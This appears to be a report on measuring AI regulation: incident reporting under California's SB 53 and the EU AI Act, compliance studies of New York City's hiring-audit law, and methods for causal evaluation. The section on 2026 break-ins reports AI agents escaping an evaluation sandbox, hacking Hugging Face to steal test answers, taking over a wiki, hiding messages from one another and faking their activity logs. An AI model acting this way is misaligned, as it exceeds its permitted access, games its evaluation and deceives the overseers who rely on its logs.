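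Health records are a good source of data on outcomes like self-harm, because hospitals and coroners were recording them long before companion chatbots existed. But death certificates have no field for chatbot use, and changes in coding rules can shift the counts. When American hospitals switched to new diagnostic codes in October 2015, some injury counts jumped or dropped solely because of the switch.

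A survey could ask users directly, but it copes badly with rare events. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has come to serious harm, and a researcher surveys 2,000 users. About 2 of them will truthfully report harm. If just 1% of the others tick the wrong box or misread the question, they add about 20 false reports, and the survey overstates the harm elevenfold. (Some harms are too rare for any kind of counting, a problem that needs other methods.)

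Researchers who send test applications control how the applications differ. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names common among white Americans received about 50% more calls from employers than those with names common among Black Americans. The same method would also work for automated hiring tools, which New York City regulates, or companion chatbots. A tester could send a chatbot the same despairing message in twenty different wordings and record how often it responds as New York's law requires. This would measure the chatbot's compliance, but not what a desperate person does after reading the response.

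Test complaints check an authority instead of a company. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the EU opened a complaints tool in August 2026, but complainants must identify themselves, so a researcher can't file under an invented name. The tool also doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Insiders can report those developers anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and companies that build on their models have their own channel. An evaluator therefore can't learn anything about frontier models from a lack of complaints about them in the general tool.

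Developers' logs would answer many of these questions, and some developers have published studies drawn from them, but outsiders mostly cannot check the results.

Victims also keep records. Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach has the same duty to report it whether the attacker is a person or an AI model, as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains. These reports don't depend on the developer noticing the breach, which mattered in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI has said it learned of the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it. But the duty covers only personal data, and a victim may never learn that the intruder was a model.

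Two independent lists can also give an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. Suppose that a regulator has 20 incident reports, outside researchers have found 30 incidents, and 12 appear on both lists. The regulator then has 12 of the researchers' 30, or 40%. If it has the same share of all incidents, the total is

20 ÷ 0.4 = 50.

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, which leaves about 12 that nobody has recorded. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents tend to appear on both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

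### When reports rise

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report:

reports = incidents × reporting rate.

After a reporting law passes, the number of reports can rise whether incidents become more or less common. Suppose there are 200 incidents in the year before the law and companies report 20% of them, which makes 40 reports. The next year there are 90 reports. If companies still reported 20% of incidents, there were 450, more than twice as many as the year before. If the law raised the reporting rate to 60%, there were only 150, a fall of a quarter.

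An evaluator can look for signs of whether a rise in reported incidents comes from more harm or better reporting. Deaths are hard to hide, so the share that gets reported changes less than it does for minor failures. If reports of minor failures triple while deaths fall from 10 to 7, better reporting is the likelier explanation, though numbers that small can also change by chance. If every category rises together, harm has probably grown. If the regulator's list used to include 20% of the incidents that outside researchers find and now includes 60%, reporting has improved. The evaluator should also divide incidents by the amount of use, which may have grown too.

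### SB 53 and the break-ins of 2026

SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true (over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage);
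- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 define a critical safety incident in identical terms, but New York allows only 72 hours to report one.

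The first hard test came in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, but they found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

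California's law did not require a report of the breach. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the incidents that came to light next, in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered outside organisations' systems and OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki.

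Arnold and Llerena went through the definition and came to a more tentative view. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the evaluation was designed to bring out hacking skill rather than an attack on a real company. They doubted the breach demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because many steps lay between it and mass death.

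The law's exemption for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. Later accounts often describe it as covering anything that happens during an evaluation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) does so in passing. More evidence of deception came in late August, after the state's official had given his view. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, so whether the deception category applies now depends mostly on the question of catastrophic risk.

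An earlier draft would probably have covered the breach. The July 2025 version of the bill counted loss of control as an incident if it damaged "rights in money or property", and counted deception without requiring proof of catastrophic risk. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the later cuts, including limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and says they addressed opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported at the time that legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking.

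A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the definition, and a narrower duty saves companies and officials some work. But the legislature said it wanted to learn of emerging risks, and three of the four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or a disaster has happened. OpenAI may have complied fully with the reporting rule in this case, but the rule did not serve its purpose, because the state learned of an emerging risk the same way everyone else did.

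Even a mandatory report would have contained little. According to the requirements reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These requirements don't specifically cover what Arnold and Llerena wanted to know: how secure the sandbox was, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warning signs. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. If that summary counts no incidents for 2026, a reader could easily conclude that little went wrong that year, even if the count is zero only because the definition of an incident is narrow.

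In August OpenAI itself asked for a broader law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of anything likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including security failures that have not yet harmed anyone.

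### The European duty

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* summarises a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. The definition does not require at least 50 victims. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. A developer has five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen to report an incident that seriously harmed people's health, violated their rights, or badly damaged property or the environment. The Next Web notes that neither deadline clearly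 applies when a model misbehaves but causes no measurable harm.

The AI Office heard about more of the 2026 cases than California did.

| Case | Who brought it to light | What the EU received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | An incident report |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic | A briefing before publication |
| OpenAI agents take over the German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
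| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | Outside researchers | No formal report as of September 18 |

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports Commission officials as saying that both companies briefed them before going public. Whether OpenAI reported the wiki takeover is less clear. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and the Swissinfo report both rely on Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who confirmed on September 7 that the Commission had received a report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. Regnier's on-the-record confirmation is the stronger evidence, but he would not say when the report came. The takeover had ended in early July, so an evaluator can't tell whether OpenAI reported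 it promptly or only once the story was public.

Euractiv also reported the Commission's statement on RubyGems, a registry where researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried in May to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv suggested that the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to qualify.

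Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered even the Hugging Face breach. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The exemption makes sense for a model that stays in the laboratory, but much less sense once the model has broken into another company, because the victim is harmed just as much whether or not the model has been released.

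The comparison is weak evidence that the EU's broader wording produced the extra reports. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, in the middle of the scandal, so OpenAI had strong reason to appear cooperative. If the duty is as uncertain as Küsters believes, some of these reports were close to voluntary, and a developer under less scrutiny might not send them.

### When a measure becomes a target

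Donald Campbell, the psychologist who wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments, also warned in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will distort it. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy, now usually called Goodhart's law. English ambulance services were a clear example in the early 2000s. The government wanted them to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services then recorded many response times just under eight minutes and far fewer just over, more because of how they kept records than because of how fast crews drove.

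SB 53's deadline is open to the same problem. The 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can still meet every deadline. If officials or investors praised developers for having few critical incidents, the easiest way to lower the count would be to interpret the definition narrowly and not search hard for incidents. Arnold and Llerena see a related risk in duties that begin only when a company conducts a risk assessment. Without minimum standards for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a shallow one or none at all.

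One remedy is to pair each measure with another that the developer does not control. If the measure is punctuality, an evaluator could record the time from the event itself to the report, and check the developer's list of incidents against those of victims and outside researchers. Another remedy is to reduce the legal risk of honest reporting. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. American aviation goes further. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A scheme for AI would need a similar limit, or a developer could escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it.

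## Measuring whether the rule is followed

Compliance should be the easiest part of the evaluation to measure, because the evaluator can compare the rule's text with what people do. But measurement can still fail, as it has with New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Several teams have studied the law closely, yet nobody knows what share of employers obey it.

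### What the law requires

The law took effect in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

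For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the same formula but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by posting it.

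The law applies only where a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's regulations, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse candidates' voices and body language. If the company gives a couple of other factors equal weight, it falls outside the law. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

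### 155 students and 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added leading internship providers and some employers from a pilot search, and removed companies far from New York. They drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers checked everything the students found.

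Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices.

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues refused to, and coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no sign of compliance but can't tell whether that is a violation. They gave seven possible explanations, which the law would treat very differently:

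| Why a document might be missing | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool meanwhile |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if the tool is covered |
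| It sends notices by email or post | No |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the law asks for a conspicuous place |

Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, in order to comply. A count of posted audits does not distinguish this company from one that ignores the law.

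### The unknown denominator

A compliance rate is a fraction:

compliance rate = covered employers that comply ÷ all covered employers.

The students could count the top of the fraction but not the bottom, because no register of covered employers exists. The answer depends almost entirely on what one assumes about it:

| Share of the 391 using covered software | Covered employers | Compliance implied by 18 audits |
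|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 92% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 25% | 98 | 18% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 100% | 391 | 5% |

The 18 audits could therefore mean that nearly half of employers obey the law or that hardly any do. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, which makes the lower rates more likely, but they don't show how many employers rely on it heavily enough for the law to cover them.

These figures assume that all 18 employers were covered and that the researchers found every posted audit, but either assumption could be wrong. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. If that is correct, the employer should be left out of the fraction. The count of audits may also be too low, because the emails led the researchers to two audits that the students had not found, and there may be more.

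The sample could also make compliance look better than it was, because the researchers' list included employers whose audits the pilot search had found. There were 14 of these employers. If all 14 stayed on the list, a random draw of 391 from 511 would have picked about 11 of them, and the other 380 employers would have posted 7 audits, or about 2%. The bias is smaller if some of the 14 had hired Cornell graduates and would have been on the list anyway.

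A legislature could largely solve the problem by making every employer above a certain size declare whether it uses hiring software, even if the answer is no. Failing to answer would then be a violation, and an inspector could check a sample of the answers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result, and collecting the audits in one public place. The problem is smaller for SB 53, because few companies are large enough to come under its heaviest duties. It does affect the law's incident reports, since nobody knows how many incidents should have been reported.

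### What the auditors knew

Auditors know about some of the audits that employers do not post. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Wright and colleagues report that several of these auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. At least some of the missing audits were therefore violations, though interviews can't show how many.

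Wright and colleagues suggest a financial motive for withholding an audit. An employer could owe at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a published audit with a low ratio might help a regulator or a rejected applicant win a larger sum in court. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer not to publish the audit and to risk the fine.

The interviews also showed where some of the numbers came from. Auditors struggled to get data because the companies that sell the software often hold it, and the law does not bind them. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or gender from their names, although the city's rules forbid this. One client had no gender data and assumed an even split because the national population is split about evenly. Another interviewee said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "pick rows that would give stellar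 results".

Sixteen people is a small sample, and some auditors who had published audits declined to take part. Most participants make money from audits and may want a broader law. However, admitting that an audit is easy to rig hardly helps their business, so that part of their account is more credible.

### Reading the posted audits

A survey like the students' counts a posted audit as compliance whatever it contains. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined what the audits contained. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, and spent hundreds of hours on the search and analysis.

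In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier study, in which only 9 of 386 ratios were that low, because those 386 ratios came from just 13 reports and most of the reports could have contained a low one. The later collection was also much larger.

Many audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit based on very few of its own applicants, or possibly none. When real data is too scarce, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will usually give every group about the same result, however biased the real tool is.

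Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits this was true of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could shift the results. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* whose group is known, and *x* further applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

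*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 known Black applicants and 55% of the most selected group, and 40 more applicants did not state their race. The published ratio, which leaves out those 40, is 0.91, a comfortable pass. If all 40 were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants falls to 50 ÷ 140 and the ratio to 0.65. If all 40 were Black and selected, the ratio rises to 1.17.

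By this method, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% is a lot of uncertainty for a document that some vendors presented as proof of fairness.

Their collection also partly addresses the problem of the unknown denominator, because employers who posted an audit in 2023 had usually accepted that the law applied to them, and the law requires a new audit every year. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have dropped the tool, and some new audits may have been late or hard to find, but a renewal rate of about half does not suggest that employers routinely comply. Some employers had also replaced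 the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so comparing the two years required a saved copy of the old one.

### Checking the city's own checks

None of these researchers could see how the city enforced the law. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential problems.

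Both teams read the same documents, so the difference in their results came from how they read them. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The state's 17 potential problems may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can have several, and some may turn out to be harmless. But even if half were harmless, the city would have missed most of the rest.

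The state auditors also tested the complaints system, on which enforcement mainly depended. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. In June 2025 the department's commissioner had told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). A low number of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are complying if three in four calls never reach the department and applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The commissioner also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools.

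The state auditors had access that no academic had, but the 32 companies they rechecked had all posted an audit. They could therefore find faults in those audits, but not companies that had hidden an audit or never commissioned one. The interviews gave the only direct evidence of hidden audits, and only the students looked at employers whether or not they had posted anything. Measuring the full compliance rate would require a random sample of employers, as the students had, and the legal power to ask each one what software it uses.

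### Would full compliance have reduced discrimination?

The law's supporters expected that if every covered employer posted an honest audit, job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would choose fairer tools to protect their reputations and stay out of court.

The first of these is doubtful. The students mostly found nothing, even with training and half an hour per employer. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 reports explained enough for an applicant to act on. An applicant who understood the ratios would still have no comparable figures for the human recruiter who might review the application instead.

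Pressure on employers is more plausible, although National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that they do not have to act on a bad result. An employer with a bad audit result now faces less legal risk from federal agencies and more from New York's courts. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without proof of intent, and in December 2025 New York State wrote such claims into its own law.

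Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers reconsider whether they need these tools at all. The company that gave them up for New York jobs fits that account. But dropping the software reduces discrimination only if whatever replaces it is fairer, and employers in the Boston and Chicago résumé experiment favoured white-sounding names long before this software was common.

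Data on what happened to applicants would help more than audits can. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model trained on the employer's current staff either recommended them or did not. The vendor could not veto or edit the research.

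Across all positions, the results look fair by the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also analyzed each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Among positions with enough data, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone through.

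Pooling can hide such gaps completely. For example, two jobs might each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. A tool selects 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the first job, and 60 Black and 30 white applicants for the second. The pooled ratio of selection rates is 1.0, although in each job one group is selected at half the rate of the other.

This matters for Local Law 144 because the city's guidance lets vendors pool data from many employers, and its sample calculation appears to merge all positions. An auditor who followed the guidance could have published the 0.90 without checking the positions where Black applicants did badly, so full compliance could have left the problem undetected and unfixed.

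The study's data runs from December 2018 to December 2022, before the law took effect, so it does not test the law itself. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the data covers only one vendor and records recommendations rather than job offers. An adverse impact can also be legal if the employer shows that the test is necessary for the job. A similar dataset from after July 2023, with a comparison group, could support a causal estimate that these compliance studies cannot. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees.

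### Scoring a voluntary promise

With a voluntary rule, the evaluator at least knows who has signed. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16, but the commitments were so vague that the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping them.

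The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on protecting model weights into three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Their disagreement on almost a quarter of the scores, despite using the same documents, shows how much the wording was open to interpretation.

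The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had five months to publish, while the others had at least fifteen.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got zero, and the other five got at most two points out of three. The study's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The abstract's figure must be right, because these scores cannot average more than 20.8%.

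A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, a problem similar to the one the students had with missing audits. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, and would then score the same as a company with none. Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

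Companies could score points for promises that did not apply to them. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 83.9%. A better scoring method would leave out companies to which a promise does not apply.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they were kept, and that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Because the companies would write these reports, Wang and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to verify them.

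## Estimating whether the rule caused a change

Even when everyone complies with a rule, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. Researchers developed most of the methods for this by studying older kinds of rules, and a 1950s campaign against speeding is an especially instructive case.

### Connecticut's crackdown on speeding

Road accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut in 1955, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, or for 60 days after a second conviction. He appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint lenient ones, so the courts soon enforced the policy. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Deaths fell 12.3% to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff called the programme "definitely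 worthwhile".

Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, considered six rival explanations for the fall, all of which have counterparts in AI.

| Rival explanation | In Connecticut | With an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Another event at the same time | A dry year, or safer new cars | A new model comes out |
| A trend already under way | Better roads and medical care | Users grow more experienced |
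| Publicity about the measurement | News of the 1955 toll makes drivers careful | News of a bad year makes companies careful |
| A change in record keeping | A new way of counting deaths | The rule itself creates a duty to report |
| Ordinary ups and downs | Deaths vary from year to year | Incidents vary even more |
| Regression to the mean | The crackdown followed an extreme year | The law followed a scandal |

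They thought that neither the weather nor safer cars was a likely explanation, and they found no change in how the state counted deaths. Ordinary year-to-year variation was harder to rule out. If deaths occur independently and the underlying risk stays the same, two yearly counts of around 300 will differ by 40 or more about one time in ten. Real counts vary more than that because one crash can kill several people.

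Regression to the mean was the most serious rival explanation. Suppose a state has either 280 or 320 deaths each year, at random and with equal probability. The year after a 320-death year will average 300 deaths, so a governor who acts only after such years will see an average fall of 20 even if the policy does nothing. Connecticut's governor had acted after the worst year of the decade, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

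A longer series helps to separate these possibilities. Campbell and Ross plotted deaths from 1951 to 1959. The jump from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice as large as the fall that followed, and that fall barely exceeded those of 1952, 1954 and 1958. Judged by size alone, the fall of 40 deaths looks like noise. But deaths did not rise in any later year up to 1959, whereas before the crackdown they had risen and fallen. Regression to the mean can explain one return to normal, but not a fall that continues for four years.

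Deaths in the neighbouring states of New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island also fell in 1956, so some of Connecticut's improvement probably had causes shared across the region. Rhode Island's rate fell even more than Connecticut's, without a crackdown. Over the next three years, however, Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and its neighbours widened every year. That is much better evidence that the crackdown worked than the figure the governor announced. The gap may understate the effect, since drivers who slowed down in Connecticut may also have done so across the border.

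Campbell and Ross concluded that there was a sustained fall but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. They relied partly on tests that the statistician Gene Glass published in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*. They reported that even his most powerful test gave a borderline result. A year later, Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) described Glass's results as statistically significant and was willing to say that the crackdown had some effect. The earlier, more guarded wording fits the reported figures better. Campbell also pointed out that a significance test addresses only ordinary variation and cannot rule out the other explanations.

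The two researchers also looked at the steps through which the rule could have affected deaths. Speeding made up a smaller share of traffic violations after the crackdown, which suggests that people drove more slowly, although police may also have become reluctant to charge speeders. Arrests for driving with a suspended licence rose from almost none to about 4–6% of suspensions, and courts acquitted a larger share of accused speeders, so the penalty was milder in practice than on paper.

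Legislators often act on AI after a bad few months, as Ribicoff did on speeding. OpenAI called for a broader reporting law in August 2026, just after its agents' break-ins became public. If California widened SB 53 in response and 2027 brought fewer break-ins, the new law would get credit for a fall that might have happened anyway. Campbell satirically advised officials who need a success whether or not the policy works to start in the worst year and the worst place. He advised officials who want to know whether the policy works to choose chronic problems, or to wait a year or two after the peak before starting.

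### Randomised introduction

The best protection against all six rival explanations is to choose at random who gets the rule first. Bad weather, new models and extreme years then affect both groups alike, apart from random differences that statistical methods can account for. Campbell suggested that governments choose the eligible areas for a pilot project through ordinary politics, then hold a public lottery between matched pairs. For reforms that will eventually reach everyone, he proposed "staged innovation", in which a lottery determines which places go first and which go last. Athey and Imbens later proved in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) that if the starting dates are random, a standard comparison of changes gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect.

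Legislatures are unlikely to exempt a random half of frontier developers from a safety law, and there are too few developers for anyone to learn much from the comparison. Agencies have more room to randomise how they apply a law. New York City's consumer department could draw lots to decide which employers to inspect this year under Local Law 144 and which to inspect next year. It could then compare how many employers in each group post audits and, if it had the right records, how their applicants fare. A chatbot operator could randomly assign users to see one of two versions of a required notice, as software companies routinely do with new features.

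A staged launch can help researchers estimate a rule's effect even if the order isn't set by lottery. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect, with most of the analysis registered in advance. It compared countries with and without access, rather than users with non-users, because people who choose to use a tool may differ from the rest in many ways. A developer that introduced a new safeguard country by country could let outsiders estimate its effect in the same way, with little extra effort.

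Campbell thought the main obstacle was political. Officials promote a reform as certain to work, so they cannot risk learning that it failed. He wanted them to commit to solving the problem instead, for example by promising to try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if nothing had improved. Legislators could write such a promise into an AI rule, but the rule's sponsor would have to admit from the start that policy A might fail.

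### Comparison around a threshold

Some rules apply only above a cut-off. Campbell's example was a fellowship that goes to every student who scores above a certain mark. Winners were more able to begin with, so their greater success in later life may not be due to the award. But students just above and just below the mark are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in later success at the cut-off is probably an effect of the award. Campbell called this comparison a regression discontinuity design and ranked it just below a true experiment.

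A regression discontinuity design needs a sharp cut-off and many cases close to it, and nobody should be able to choose which side they fall on. SB 53 has sharp cut-offs, at 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions. Very few companies are near either figure, and a developer can plan a training run to stop just short of 10²⁶. If several developers did so, that would be evidence that the law had changed behaviour, though not in the way its sponsors wanted.

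If a hiring law covered only employers with at least 100 staff, an evaluator could compare employers with 90 to 99 staff to those with 100 to 109. The evaluator would first check that an unusual number of employers had not stopped growing at 99 staff. The result would apply to medium-sized employers and might not hold for a company with 50,000 staff.

### Difference-in-differences

Most AI laws begin on a fixed date in one place and not in another. For these an evaluator can compare changes, as Campbell and Ross did with Connecticut's neighbours. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and call it the most common way to estimate causal effects in the social sciences. The formula is

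effect = (after − before, where the rule applies) − (after − before, where it does not).

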